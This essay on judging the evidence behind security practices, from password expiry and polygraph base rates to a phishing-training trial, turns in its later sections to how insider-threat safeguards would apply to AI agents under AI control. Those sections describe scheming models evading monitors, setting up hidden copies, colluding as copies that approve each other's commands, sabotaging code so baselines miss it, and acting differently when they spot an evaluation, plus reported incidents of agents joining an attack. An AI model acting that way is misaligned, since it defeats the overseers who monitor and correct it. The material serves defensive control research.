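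Researchers studied password expiration at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months. The university gave them the encrypted password histories of about 10,000 closed accounts, and they recovered enough passwords to study 7,752 of these accounts. They then wrote a program that tried small changes to an old password, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". On average, the program worked out a later password from an earlier one in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each. A thief who had an old password but could only guess on the login page could still get into about 17% of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average.

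The 7,752 accounts may have had weaker passwords than the rest, because the researchers could only include accounts where they had already cracked at least one password. But even if the program had failed on every excluded account, it would have succeeded on about 31% of the total. The program failed on more than half of the accounts it tried, so forced changes do stop some thieves, but the study shows that the practice achieves much less than its supporters assumed.

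NIST dropped regular password changes from its guidelines in 2017, as Biometric Update's *NIST finalizes digital ID guidelines, eliminates changing of passwords* reported. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now forbid organisations that follow them from requiring periodic changes, though these organisations must still force a change if there is evidence that a password is compromised.

In the intervening years, social media staff at the US Federal Trade Commission treated habit as evidence. Lorrie Cranor, a technologist at the agency, asked them why it was telling the public to change passwords often. According to Slashdot's *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says*, they replied that it must be good advice because the agency changed its own passwords every 60 days. Cranor then took the matter to the chief information officer, who asked for research,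 and the most relevant study was the one from North Carolina.

### When experience deserves trust

A practitioner might reply that she is relying on twenty years of experience, not custom. Psychologists have long disagreed about how much such experience is worth. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein, who helped develop the critical decision method, studied experts with impressively good intuitions. When they explored their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they found that they agreed most of the time.

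They treat skilled intuition as recognition. An expert notices a cue, often without being aware of it, and the cue brings back what she has learned from similar cases. This requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and a chance to learn them through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses who care for newborn babies can meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, and they had seen enough sick babies to learn the signs. Stock pickers do not meet the first condition, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future.

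Confidence in a judgment is poor evidence that these conditions hold. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt he understood each candidate. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* a clear consensus among researchers that expertise exists but emerges only under identifiable conditions.

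One can use these conditions to argue that investigators have little skill at sensing who is a malicious insider:

1. Skilled intuition requires reliable cues and rapid, clear feedback.
2. Malicious insiders give investigators few reliable cues.
3. Investigators rarely get rapid, clear feedback on whether a suspect was malicious.
4. So an investigator's feeling that someone is malicious deserves little trust on the strength of her experience alone.

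Since the first premise requires both conditions, the conclusion follows if either the second or the third premise is true.

The first premise has good support because it comes from two researchers who began on opposite sides. There is a slight risk of circularity, though, because Kahneman and Klein infer that long-term political events are unpredictable partly from experts' failure to predict them. If people call an environment irregular only after its experts have failed, no one can use the condition to decide in advance which experts to trust. The feedback condition avoids this problem because a researcher can count how often an investigator learns the truth.

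The second premise is uncertain. Some cues are excellent, such as Robert Hanssen's repeated searches for his own name in the FBI's case system. But Kahneman and Klein say the cues for predicting loan defaults are weak because so few borrowers default, and malicious insiders are presumably rarer still. They also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found that experienced personnel selectors and intelligence analysts, whose work somewhat resembles insider investigation, performed poorly. Auditors were skilled with firm figures such as unpaid invoices, but Shanteau told Kahneman and Klein that auditors may do much worse with signs of fraud. Unlike borrowers, insiders may also learn which signs investigators look for and avoid them.

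The third premise is the strongest. An investigator may go years without a confirmed case, and she will probably never hear about the guilty people she cleared.

The little feedback she gets may even be misleading. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. An investigator could make a similar mistake. Suppose she restricts a loyal employee's access and asks his colleagues to watch him. He grows resentful and resigns, taking some files with him, and she concludes that she was right about him.

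The practitioners' best reply is that an investigator usually has to decide whether some activity is odd for this person in this job, and whether the explanation for it is true. She seldom has to sense who is a spy. She gets plenty of feedback on her decisions, because most alarms have an innocent cause, such as a backup program or a new project, and she can often confirm it within the hour. Kahneman and Klein's own argument supports this reply. They think most professionals have real skill in some parts of their job and not in others, which they call "fractionated expertise", and they count recognising an abnormal situation as a sign of true expertise.

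She could add that it is unclear what would replace her judgement. Kahneman might suggest a statistical model. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, such models predicted better than professionals in 63 of them and worse in eight. But Kahneman and Klein agree that a model needs a reliable measure of the outcome and a set of similar cases, and employers have neither for malicious insiders.

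This reply is convincing for innocent alarms but much less so for the few that matter most. An investigator gets the same feedback whether the explanation she accepts is true or false, because either way the case closes and nothing happens. The FBI security officer who doubted the warning about Leandro Aragoncillo had no reason to question his judgement for months. So a researcher can put a fair amount of trust in an investigator who says a search was unusual for someone in payroll, but should put little in one who says she could tell the employee was lying.

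### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The rarity of insiders causes problems for formal tests too. The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the trait being tested for. When it is very low, most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate test will be innocent.

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns the polygraph, or lie detector, which records bodily responses such as heart rate while someone answers questions. US agencies have used it to screen staff for spies. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee imagined testing 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This was generous, because the committee reported a median of 0.86 in laboratory studies and thought that real screening was almost certainly less accurate than tests about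 a specific incident.

If the examiners set the test to catch 80% of spies, eight of the ten spies fail it, along with 1,598 loyal employees. Only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. The examiners can make the test less sensitive so that only 39 loyal employees fail, but then it catches only two of the ten spies.

The general formula for the share of flagged people who are guilty is

share = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

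where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of guilty people the test flags and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags. In the first version of the test, *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 1,598 / 9,990, or about 0.16:

(0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.16) ≈ 0.5%

A higher base rate changes the result dramatically, even though the test stays the same:

| Base rate | Share of flagged people who are guilty, if the test catches 80% of spies | The same share, if the test catches 20% |
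|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (10 in 10,000) | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 34% |
| 5% | 21% | 73% |
| 20% | 56% | 93% |

If a company traced a leak to a group of 20 people, one of whom must be responsible, the base rate would be 5%. A test that is nearly useless for screening the whole workforce would then be of some use. But *f* may change. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react as liars do if others believe they are guilty, and all 20 employees would know they were under suspicion.

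The figures also show why an investigator learns so slowly. If she followed up everyone who failed the more sensitive test, she would investigate about 200 people for each spy. Doctors who screen for a rare disease can usually give a more accurate second test to anyone who tests positive, but the committee found no such test for the polygraph. It concluded that agencies should treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against the employee. The same applies to any insider-threat alarm with similar error rates.

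The polygraph also shows that whether a practice works and why it works are separate questions. The committee thought that screening probably had some value in deterring spies and prompting people to confess. Both effects depend on people believing that the test can detect lies, whether or not it can. An agency could therefore be right that polygraphs reduce spying but wrong that they do so by catching liars. The committee warned that overconfidence in the polygraph might lead agencies to relax other safeguards. A spy who knew how unreliable the test was would also have less reason to fear it.

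Congress told the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to revamp its polygraph programme in light of these findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding the programme and ending polygraph screening as options.

### A trial of phishing training

Clicking a phishing link is much more common than spying, so researchers can study it with a proper experiment. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this training among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system.

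The hospital system randomly divided its staff into five groups and sent each person a fake email in each of eight months, using ten different emails in all. People who clicked saw only an error message if they were in the control group, and a training page if they were in one of the other four. The training page was either fixed advice or an interactive exercise, and was either general or about the email the person had just clicked on.

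The training reduced clicking only slightly. Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. With adjustments for the choice of email and other factors, training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%, a statistically significant difference. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the eighth month, 56% of staff had clicked at least once.

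An employer without a control group could easily misread such figures. If it sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June, clicks would fall by more than 90% and the training would seem highly effective.

Ho and colleagues also give reason to doubt that studying the advice helped people. More than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Much of the small benefit may therefore have come from being reminded that phishing exists. People who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than people who started one but didn't finish. Those who finished may have been more careful to begin with, although people who finished the fixed pages did no better than those who didn't.

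The hospital system also requires staff to take a security course every year. Staff who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. This evidence is weaker because nobody assigned the course dates at random.

The hospital system's security chief, Scott Currie, has a reasonable case for training staff anyway. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), about 15,000 potentially malicious emails a month could get through even if the filters worked 99.9% of the time. If each reached one reader and was as persuasive as the average fake, training would prevent roughly 250 clicks a month and leave about 1,800. Preventing 250 clicks may be worth the expense, but an organisation that depends on its staff not to click has a weak defence.

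The trial also measured clicks, not stolen data, and did not record whether trained staff reported emails faster. Reporting might matter more, since a fast response can stop a break-in even after someone has clicked, as it did at the water utility that CISA tested.

### Claims that no observation could refute

Password changes and phishing training both became standard before anyone had tested them well. Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017) that many claims in the field are unfalsifiable, which may partly explain why these practices weren't well tested first.

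Refuting the claim that a secure password must contain special characters would require finding a secure password without them. But nobody can observe that a password is secure, only that no one has broken it yet. Defenders of the rule could define a secure password as one with special characters, but the claim would then be true by definition and give no information about whether those characters stop thieves.

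Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* that a newly discovered attack can justify adding a safeguard, but no observation can ever justify removing one, so "once we go wrong we stay wrong". Anyone who has worked under a long security policy will probably recognise this problem.

In 1978, for example, two researchers recommended the rule about special characters, assuming it would push people toward random-looking passwords. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which was sensible but made it hard to check what people were choosing. According to Herley and van Oorschot, researchers apparently made few attempts to test the assumption over the next three decades, and when they did test it, it proved false. NIST now forbids such rules too.

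Security people did eventually abandon forced password changes, so it must be possible to persuade them to drop a safeguard. Zhang and colleagues managed it by testing a narrower claim than "password changes improve security". They asked whether a new password keeps out someone who knows the old one, and the result could have gone either way. Herley and van Oorschot cite this North Carolina study as an example of severely testing a belief. They agree that evidence can refute a claim about measured outcomes, but complain that security people seldom make such claims.

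An interviewer can apply this by asking a practitioner what she would expect to see if her practice didn't work. The investigator who phones managers might answer that some employees whose managers had vouched for them would later turn out to be thieves. The researcher can then look for such cases. If the practitioner can't think of anything, her confidence in the practice probably doesn't come from having watched it succeed.

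### Practices that no trial can test

Dropping every practice that lacks this kind of evidence would be a mistake. Herley and van Oorschot acknowledge that many sensible measures rest on unfalsifiable claims, and that much of security is engineering. Some practices also can't be tested in a trial.

Testing a safeguard against a rare event takes a very large trial. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference in clicks, before allowing for multiple comparisons. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 steals data each year, and that a safeguard halves this rate. By the same kind of calculation, a trial would need about 63,000 employees in each group for a year, and the employer would have to discover every theft. Many safeguards also protect a whole company at once, so the employer could not withhold them from half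 the staff. The absence of a trial is therefore no evidence against a safeguard aimed at rare malicious insiders.

Some of these safeguards are also easy to check by testing them. If a company claims that its production engineers can't delete audit logs, one of the engineers can try. If the attempt fails, it takes little further argument to conclude that the rule makes it harder for them to hide a theft.

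The argument for forced password changes also sounded strong, and Zhang and colleagues themselves call it "unquestionably sound" at a general level. It failed because people responded to the rule by changing a single character in their passwords. A plausible mechanism is thus decent evidence for a safeguard that a machine enforces, but much weaker evidence for one that depends on how people respond. Approval rules and staff training both depend heavily on people's responses.

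Researchers can often test one step of such a practice even if they can't test the whole. For example, they could send approvers a few planted requests that the approvers should refuse, and count the refusals. This would not show how many thefts the approvers prevent, but if they approve every planted request, any benefit of the practice is very unlikely to come from their vigilance.

The evidence a practice needs should also depend on how bad it would be to be wrong about it. A phone call to a manager takes five minutes, so a company can reasonably keep making such calls on the word of an experienced investigator. A test that casts suspicion on 1,598 loyal employees needs much stronger evidence.

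### A scale of evidence

Evidence about a practice can be put in rough order of strength:

| Evidence | What it can show | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One account | The practice may exist and is worth checking | The practitioner may be reciting policy or misremembering |
| Independent accounts | The practice probably exists in more than one place | The practitioners may have had the same training or read the same source |
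| Documents that agree | The practice took place, and roughly how often | Staff may fill in records to satisfy an auditor |
| Observation | How people carry it out on an ordinary day | People may behave differently when watched, and rare events may not occur |
| A test with a measured outcome | Whether the practice has the effect in question | The outcome may be the wrong one, or the result may not hold elsewhere |

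RAND listed some attacks for which there was no public evidence because multiple experts vouched for them. Its evidence for those attacks was at best a set of independent accounts. The ranking of types of evidence is only approximate, because a good set of records can be more informative than a week of observation, and a badly designed test can be worse than either.

There can also be strong evidence that a practice exists and almost none that it works, so a researcher should grade each of the three questions separately. Take the invented claim about the insider-threat team that always calls the manager first. Suppose an investigator tells the researcher this, and two investigators at unrelated companies describe the same practice and say it helps. Only the first investigator gives a reason, which is that managers know what their staff are working on. Her company then lets the researcher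 read 60 case files, and 52 of them record a call to the manager before the team opened the case.

Documents support the claim that her company follows the practice, though "always" should become "usually". Only independent accounts support the claim that it works. The files may show that 40 of the calls ended the matter, but a call that wrongly cleared a thief would look the same in them. The second and third investigators' accounts add little here, because they would not have heard about their mistakes either. Only one account supports the reason given for the practice.

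A test could improve on this evidence. With the company's permission, some employees could copy files they have no business reason to open, without their managers knowing about the test. The team would phone the manager first in half of these cases, chosen at random, and check the logs first in the other half. The researcher would then count how many cases the team wrongly closed in each half. To test whether the calls help because managers know the work, the researcher could look at false alarms that arise outside the test, and compare calls to long-serving managers with calls to managers who had just taken over a team. If that explanation is right, the new managers should clear up fewer of these alarms. Until someone runs these tests, the researcher can report that one team usually phones the manager first and that three practitioners think such calls help.

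## Established practices that AI control proposals leave out, and whether they suit AI agents

A trial with planted files might show that calling the manager first works on employees. Even a clear result might be of little use to AI control researchers, because an AI agent has no manager who has known it for years. They also need to know whether their field has overlooked a practice, and whether that practice would still work if the insider were a program running in thousands of copies.

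Broad claims of neglect are common. In January 2025, Paul Martin, a former head of the British centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in the RUSI commentary *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* that security practitioners were mostly not thinking about AI and that AI experts were mostly not thinking about insider risk. This was a little too strong even then. A month later, in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, Shlegeris told security people that their work on insider threats was closely related to his. Claims that a single practice is neglected are easier to check, and some are wrong.

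### Keeping administrators away from their own logs

The systems administrator who replied to Shlegeris's post described an arrangement in which the people who run most of a large company's machines can't touch the logs of their own actions or the system that grants access. A separate team runs both systems, has access to nothing else, and makes only the changes the security department asks for. The security staff may be able to read the logs but can't alter anything. Anyone who wanted to misuse a machine and then hide it would need help from another team.

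NIST's catalogue contains the same rule, and CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* lists it in the moderate and high baselines, including those for industrial equipment. The rule is therefore well established as a written standard. It is less clear how many companies follow it, and the administrator introduced the example with the word "ideally".

The administrator told Shlegeris that his account lacked some "practical nuance", and gave this arrangement as an example. The complaint is fair to the post, which doesn't mention logs, but less fair to the field as a whole. *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's list of threats includes a model that sets up a hidden copy of itself outside the monitoring. But listing a threat is easier than deciding which teams and agents may edit the monitoring software.

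That decision matters because AI companies want agents to work on their software, and their monitoring is software too. An agent asked to make logging cheaper would have a good reason to change which events the company records. A company could bar agents from the code and settings of its logs and access rules, and have people do that work. It would lose fairly little, since this is a small part of what it wants agents to do.

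Separation of duties is harder to enforce if permissions keep changing. John "Four" Flynn, who runs security at Google DeepMind, told Kahn that access rules based on job roles can quickly break down for agents. One agent may do the work of several roles, and it may be unclear which employee it is working for. Flynn would prefer permissions that depend on the agent's current task. However, Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* warns that conflicts between duties can span several systems, so an agent that moves between twenty systems could collect two incompatible permissions without any single system showing a problem. Flexible permissions would therefore need a few fixed exclusions, most obviously for logs and access rules.

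### Replacing privileged access with audited automation

Google calls its version of this practice Zero Touch Prod. Every change to its live systems has to come from automation, pass a check by software, or go through an emergency route that leaves a record. In its book on secure systems, Google describes the safe proxies that carry out engineers' commands. A proxy first checks that the engineer belongs to a group that may make the request. If the command is risky, someone in a second group has to approve it. The servers reject direct commands except in emergencies.

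Google also audits cases where someone still needed special access, partly to find out which tool was missing. If engineers keep using the emergency route for the same repair, the company can build a tool for it so that they no longer need to bypass the proxy.

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod, its own project, could have prevented or reduced the impact of about 13% of the outages the company evaluated. That estimate concerns accidents, and Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, also present the project mainly as protection against typing errors and misdirected tests, with malicious insiders as an additional risk. The practice is far from universal. *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, a talk for security practitioners, describes engineers who work directly in production every day, even at companies with strong security programmes.

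Shlegeris mentions safe administrative tools in his post, though some commenters thought he had overlooked narrow access of this kind. One guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit of agents with no more than 20% of the access. Shlegeris, a control researcher, had also read published work on the practice. In Redwood Research's *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention*, he recommends Google's book, explains the emergency route, and says that similar techniques can apply to AI control.

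Shlegeris had taken the idea further in an earlier Redwood Research post, *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, where he suggested that human staff could give up their own access and ask an administrator AI for what they need in plain English. A dishonest employee may find it harder to hide a harmful side effect in an English request than in a carefully written command. Google's *AI in SRE* outlines guardrails for agents that repair production systems, with one component to reason about a fault and another to carry out the repair.

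So AI control proposals mostly haven't neglected this practice, but it is still uncertain how much of an agent's work it can cover. It works best for jobs that people can describe in advance, such as restarting a server. Google lets a few teams that debug low-level infrastructure keep an open command line, though they need approval to use it. Google also exempts some early development and experiments without sensitive data from its rule that only reviewed code may run, because the rule would slow them down. Much of AI research is early development and experiments, so an AI company that copied Google's exemptions could exempt much of the work it most wants agents to do.

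### A third of a reviewer's week

People who watch their colleagues' activity or read logs all day get used to false alarms, so managers suggested limiting monitoring to about a third of each person's time. This is the least established of the five practices, because nobody seems to have tested the figure.

Kelly did not raise this limit with Shlegeris. Carlucci and colleagues come closest to complaining about it, describing how an accident might develop as agents make more code changes and the number of reviewers stays the same. Control researchers could reply that they already expect human review to fall behind and plan to automate most of it. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, report that a prototype at Google DeepMind has examined a million coding tasks and passes suspicious ones to people.

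An automated monitor doesn't get bored, but the people who review the events it flags still can. Shah and Flynn say that most of the flagged events involved no hostile intent, and that the agent had usually misunderstood its task or been too eager to finish it. Reviewers of agents therefore see long runs of innocent cases, as analysts in security operations centres do.

The limit also changes how many reviewers a company needs. Suppose its agents complete a million tasks a week, the monitor flags one in a thousand, and each flagged task takes ten minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take about 167 hours a week. Four or five people could do that if they spent their whole 40-hour week on it, but a company that kept to the limit would need 13. If the company planned for only five, its reviewers might approve cases without reading them.

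AI companies are well placed to test the managers' figure. They could mix harmless fake incidents into the flagged tasks, randomly assign reviewers to spend a third, two thirds or all of their week on monitoring, and count how many fakes each group caught.

### What Kelly and Shlegeris learned from each other

The remaining two practices came up in March 2025, when Shlegeris interviewed Kelly on stage. The transcript is a rare record of security knowledge passing between the two fields. Kelly joined the FBI at the end of 2001, just after the Hanssen case, and spent his career on cybercrime and national security. He said early on that he would discuss only what the US government had made public.

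Kelly recommended a partly independent insider-threat team. In US agencies, the security department usually vets new staff, while a much smaller insider-threat team receives data from across the agency and can investigate what it finds. Kelly wanted the two kept separate to prevent conflicts of interest. For example, the department that cleared an employee has a reason not to discover that it made a mistake. Shlegeris suggested that separation also helps because every part of an organisation presses for looser rules so that it can get more done. Edward Snowden, for example, obtained colleagues' passwords by saying that he needed them for his job.

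US agencies must have an insider-threat programme, so the team is well established. Its independence has less support, since Kelly offered it only as a good idea, and he did not accuse control researchers of neglecting it. Carlucci and colleagues came closer to that criticism when they found that AI companies' public documents name someone who can widen a model's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. At least one AI company has let outsiders test its internal monitoring, which partly answers the criticism, but an outside test lasts weeks and an insider-threat team works all year.

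This practice should suit AI companies well, because the conflict of interest is between people. Engineers who want agents to work faster will ask for fewer alerts and interruptions, regardless of how the agents behave. The team that decides which alerts to keep should not report to those engineers, and it needs the authority to pause an agent.

Kelly also recommended planning for failure. Organisations keep plans for running the business during a disaster, restoring their systems and managing a crisis. He expected alignment and AI control to fail at some point too, and wondered what plans existed for that. Here he came closest to saying that the field had left something out. Shlegeris replied that he had written about what to do after catching an AI misbehaving, and that a podcast on hunting down an escaped AI would appear within days.

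Control researchers had at least started work on response by early 2025, and official guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA followed in October 2026. Recovery is harder than response. A company that dismisses a dishonest engineer can reread the code she wrote. But if agents have written most of its software, the company may have to decide which parts to trust while still using all of them, and it can't safely ask the same agents to check.

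Shlegeris asked Kelly how far organisations test their safeguards by paying someone to attack them. Kelly gave the example of airport screening, but said that testing a person is harder because investigators need specific grounds for suspicion before they set up a sting. Offering to buy secrets from a randomly chosen employee would be highly unusual. Shlegeris said that, until they prepared for the event, he had not considered that entrapping people is not allowed. He was used to AIs, "where you can kind of do what you want".

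In US law, entrapment is a defence for someone whom government agents induced to commit a crime. It therefore restricts the FBI more than private employers, who routinely send their staff fake phishing emails. Any lawyer could have explained this to Shlegeris, but he had no reason to look up a restriction that had never occurred to him. He learned of it by talking to someone who had worked under it.

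The transcript also shows the limits of this kind of interview. Most of the questions and answers were about how agencies handle insiders in general. Kelly was careful to say when he didn't know something, and he would not confirm Shlegeris's suggestion that agencies spend roughly similar effort on vetting and on monitoring. He was never asked about a particular case he had worked on, which is where the critical decision method would have started.

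### What the practices assume about insiders

All five practices grew up around human staff, and each takes something about them for granted:

| Practice | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Separate teams for machines, logs and access rules | The teams won't all work together to cause harm |
| Audited automation with a second approver | The approver is independent of the requester, and people fear what an audit will find |
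| Limited monitoring hours | Suspicious events are rare enough for people to read |
| A small insider-threat team | Most staff are loyal, so the hostile few stand out |
| Response plans | The organisation can remove the suspect and carry on |

*GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) estimates that under 0.1% of employees are malicious insiders. But it allows that nearly all of a company's AI agents could be hostile at once, and that neither dismissal nor prosecution would deter them.

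A small calculation shows why this matters for reviewers. Suppose that one employee in a thousand is hostile, and that a company picks a random colleague to approve each risky command. The chance that both the requester and the approver are hostile is about

0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million

Now suppose that an AI model also has a one in a thousand chance of being hostile, and that one copy of it approves another's commands. If the model is hostile, both copies are, so the chance that both are hostile is still one in a thousand, and the second copy adds no protection. A third human approver would reduce the company's risk about a thousandfold again, but a third copy of the model would not reduce it at all. In Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris similarly argues that random reviewers work well in a company with very few spies but are useless against a model that schemes consistently.

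Copies of a model may not always behave identically, because they have different tasks and see different information. In the attack on Hugging Face, some 500 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had been in contact did not take part. If those agents ran on the same model, a second copy is a better check than the calculation suggests. But about 700 did take part, and the agents had been able to talk to each other.

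*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) suggests having models from different companies check each other's work. This is probably better than using copies of the same model. But developers train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so the models may still share some faults. A human approver is more clearly independent but much slower.

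The threat of detection might still deter an agent. Shlegeris argues in Redwood Research's post that a scheming AI would be very reluctant to let its developer discover the scheming, since its position would become much worse. It might therefore behave well, at least until it had a good chance of succeeding. A human spy may also wait for a good opportunity, but many employees who are tempted to steal never do, because they have a career and a family to lose. A company therefore can't assume that audits discourage its agents, and needs audits that catch misbehavior.

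Martin and Mercer would instead try to deter criminals and foreign states, by convincing them that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider would fail and become public. This seems sensible because the people being deterred can feel fear, but it does nothing about a hostile model that no one planted or manipulated.

Because investigators assume that most staff are loyal, they often look for the exceptions by comparing an employee with her colleagues. An engineer who downloads far more files than the rest of her team stands out. But if the agents on a team are all copies of the same model and all write subtly faulty code, comparing them will not reveal the problem. Flynn told Kahn that a monitor should have a baseline of an agent's normal behaviour for each task and react to deviations. This would detect a model whose behaviour changes, but not one that had sabotaged its work from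 the start, because the sabotage would be part of the baseline.

Removing a suspect from sensitive work is the hardest practice to apply to AI agents. When the FBI suspected Hanssen, it moved him to a job without sensitive access until it could arrest him. Shlegeris told Kelly that if a company grows suspicious of one AI, it becomes suspicious of all its AI workers, and it is "hard to simultaneously fire everybody". He thought the closest human case might be a foreign power infiltrating a whole department. Kelly could not say whether that was a good comparison.

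A commenter on Shlegeris's post argued that a company with 100 developers can dismiss the one who keeps pushing insecure code and lose about 1% of its team, but if 100 agents share a model, any remedy affects all of them. The commenter expected this to lead companies to use agents with specialised roles, like those of human staff. Specialised roles would limit what each agent can damage, but the agents could still share a fault if they ran on the same model.

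The disruption from switching off its models also gives a company a strong reason to explain an incident away. Keeping an older model, or people, ready to take over essential work could reduce that temptation. A company can also restrict all its agents at once if the measure is narrow enough. After its models took unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which disrupted its work much less than switching the models off would have.

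### Testing one insider many times

Having many copies of one model also has advantages for testing. A sting against an employee takes months of skilled work, and investigators learn about only one person. Shlegeris told Kelly, who agreed, that a company testing an AI is effectively testing an employee who lives for a million years, so it could reasonably spend a thousand person-years on the test. Martin and Mercer add that language models are endlessly patient and that automated tests run extremely quickly.

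Several limits on testing people therefore largely disappear. The company doesn't need grounds for suspicion before it tests an agent. It can repeat a test with one detail changed, such as whether the agent believes anyone is watching. It can also keep an agent that notices a fake offer from telling other agents, whereas an employee would warn her colleagues. The base rate matters less too, because the company is investigating one model instead of searching for ten spies among 10,000 staff.

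The number of tests still limits what a company can conclude. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without misbehaving, the company can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one in a thousand such situations:

0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%

However, a rate of one in a thousand could mean up to 1,000 incidents in a million tasks. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests. Unlike a person, a model can be tested that many times, but the results are informative only if the tests resemble the situations that matter.

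Tests that use fake situations also have to fool the model. Anthropic cautions that a model may behave differently if it recognises a situation as an evaluation. Shlegeris thinks AIs are easier to fool than employees because they see so much less of the world, though that advantage probably shrinks as models improve. Heavy testing may also make agents more reckless, because an agent that has met thousands of fake situations might reasonably assume that a real one is fake. In Anthropic's four break-ins, staff had told the models that they were in a simulation when they were not.

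The million-year employee is also an exaggeration. AI companies replace their models every few months and must test each new one, because they can't reuse the old model's results. They can reuse the tests, at least until the tests become familiar to the models. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgrade to a deployed system may get less scrutiny than the original did.

### Whether personnel security carries over

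Martin and Mercer make the fullest case for applying what practitioners know about staff to AI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works just as well if "entity" replaces "person". They then compare human and AI insiders, for example in how much access they have, whether an outsider directs them, how well they hide and when they begin to betray trust. Where the two are similar, a safeguard developed for one may suit the other, even though their behaviour has very different causes.

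Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, measures taken after it grants access, and foundations such as governance and culture. The first group is the hardest to transfer to AI agents. They concede that none of the checks on a job applicant applies directly to an AI, and offer looser analogies. The document a developer publishes with a model is a little like a CV, and a public body could keep something like a criminal record for AI systems. Employers also use psychological assessments, but research on the "personality" of models has had patchy results.

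Their argument is stronger for the period after an organisation grants access. Most known human insiders turned against their organisation after they joined, so a single check at the start would have missed them. An AI system can also change after deployment, for example if well-meaning developers keep editing its instructions or an attacker inserts new ones. People who change roles often keep their old access, a problem known as *privilege creep*. The same can happen to an agent if nobody withdraws a permission after the task is done. Neither point depends on what goes on inside the model, so both should hold even if the comparison with human psychology is poor.

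They admit that the evidence is thin for both humans and AIs. Their examples of AI insiders in 2025 were mostly laboratory experiments, and a robot that persuaded other robots to leave a showroom in Shanghai. The incidents of 2026 would have been much better examples.

The most direct objection comes from a commenter, hmartyb, who argues that AI is a tool, so it has no intentions and can't betray anyone. hmartyb added that an aligned AI, unlike an employee, wouldn't plug in a USB stick it found in the car park. Martin and Mercer partly agree about intentions, saying that a language model's misleading answers don't show deceitful intent because such models lack consciousness in the human sense.

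But the official definitions of insider threat include unwitting harm, and several of the practices were useful against accidents before they were applied to AI. Google's 13% of outages, for example, were not caused by spies. A company that regards its agents as mere tools still has good reason to deny them access to the logs, send their commands through a proxy and plan for failure. The objection is stronger against safeguards that assume a motive, since there is little sense in trying to frighten a tool or study its character.

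### Apollo Research's proposal to government

The same overlap between accident and malice is why Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network urge the US government to treat AI models as insider risks. In their memo, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out that models used by the military increasingly have an insider's authorised access, and could do damage with it on purpose or by mistake. By June 2026 a Pentagon AI platform had over 1.3 million users, and agents that staff built on it could work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

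The memo's most useful point is a legal one. Most insider-risk rules define an insider as a person or as personnel, so an insider-threat team could follow its own rules and ignore an AI model completely. Changing the definition would take little effort and would settle whose job it is to investigate.

Pistillo and colleagues also want the government to adapt the safeguards it already uses for cleared staff, including common standards for granting access, continuous vetting, monitoring on classified networks, and early help for employees who seem to be heading toward a harmful act. For models, they recommend at least adversarial testing in realistic conditions, continuous monitoring, and further safeguards in case a model evades both. Agencies would decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model, and how to contain it, revoke its access and review the case.

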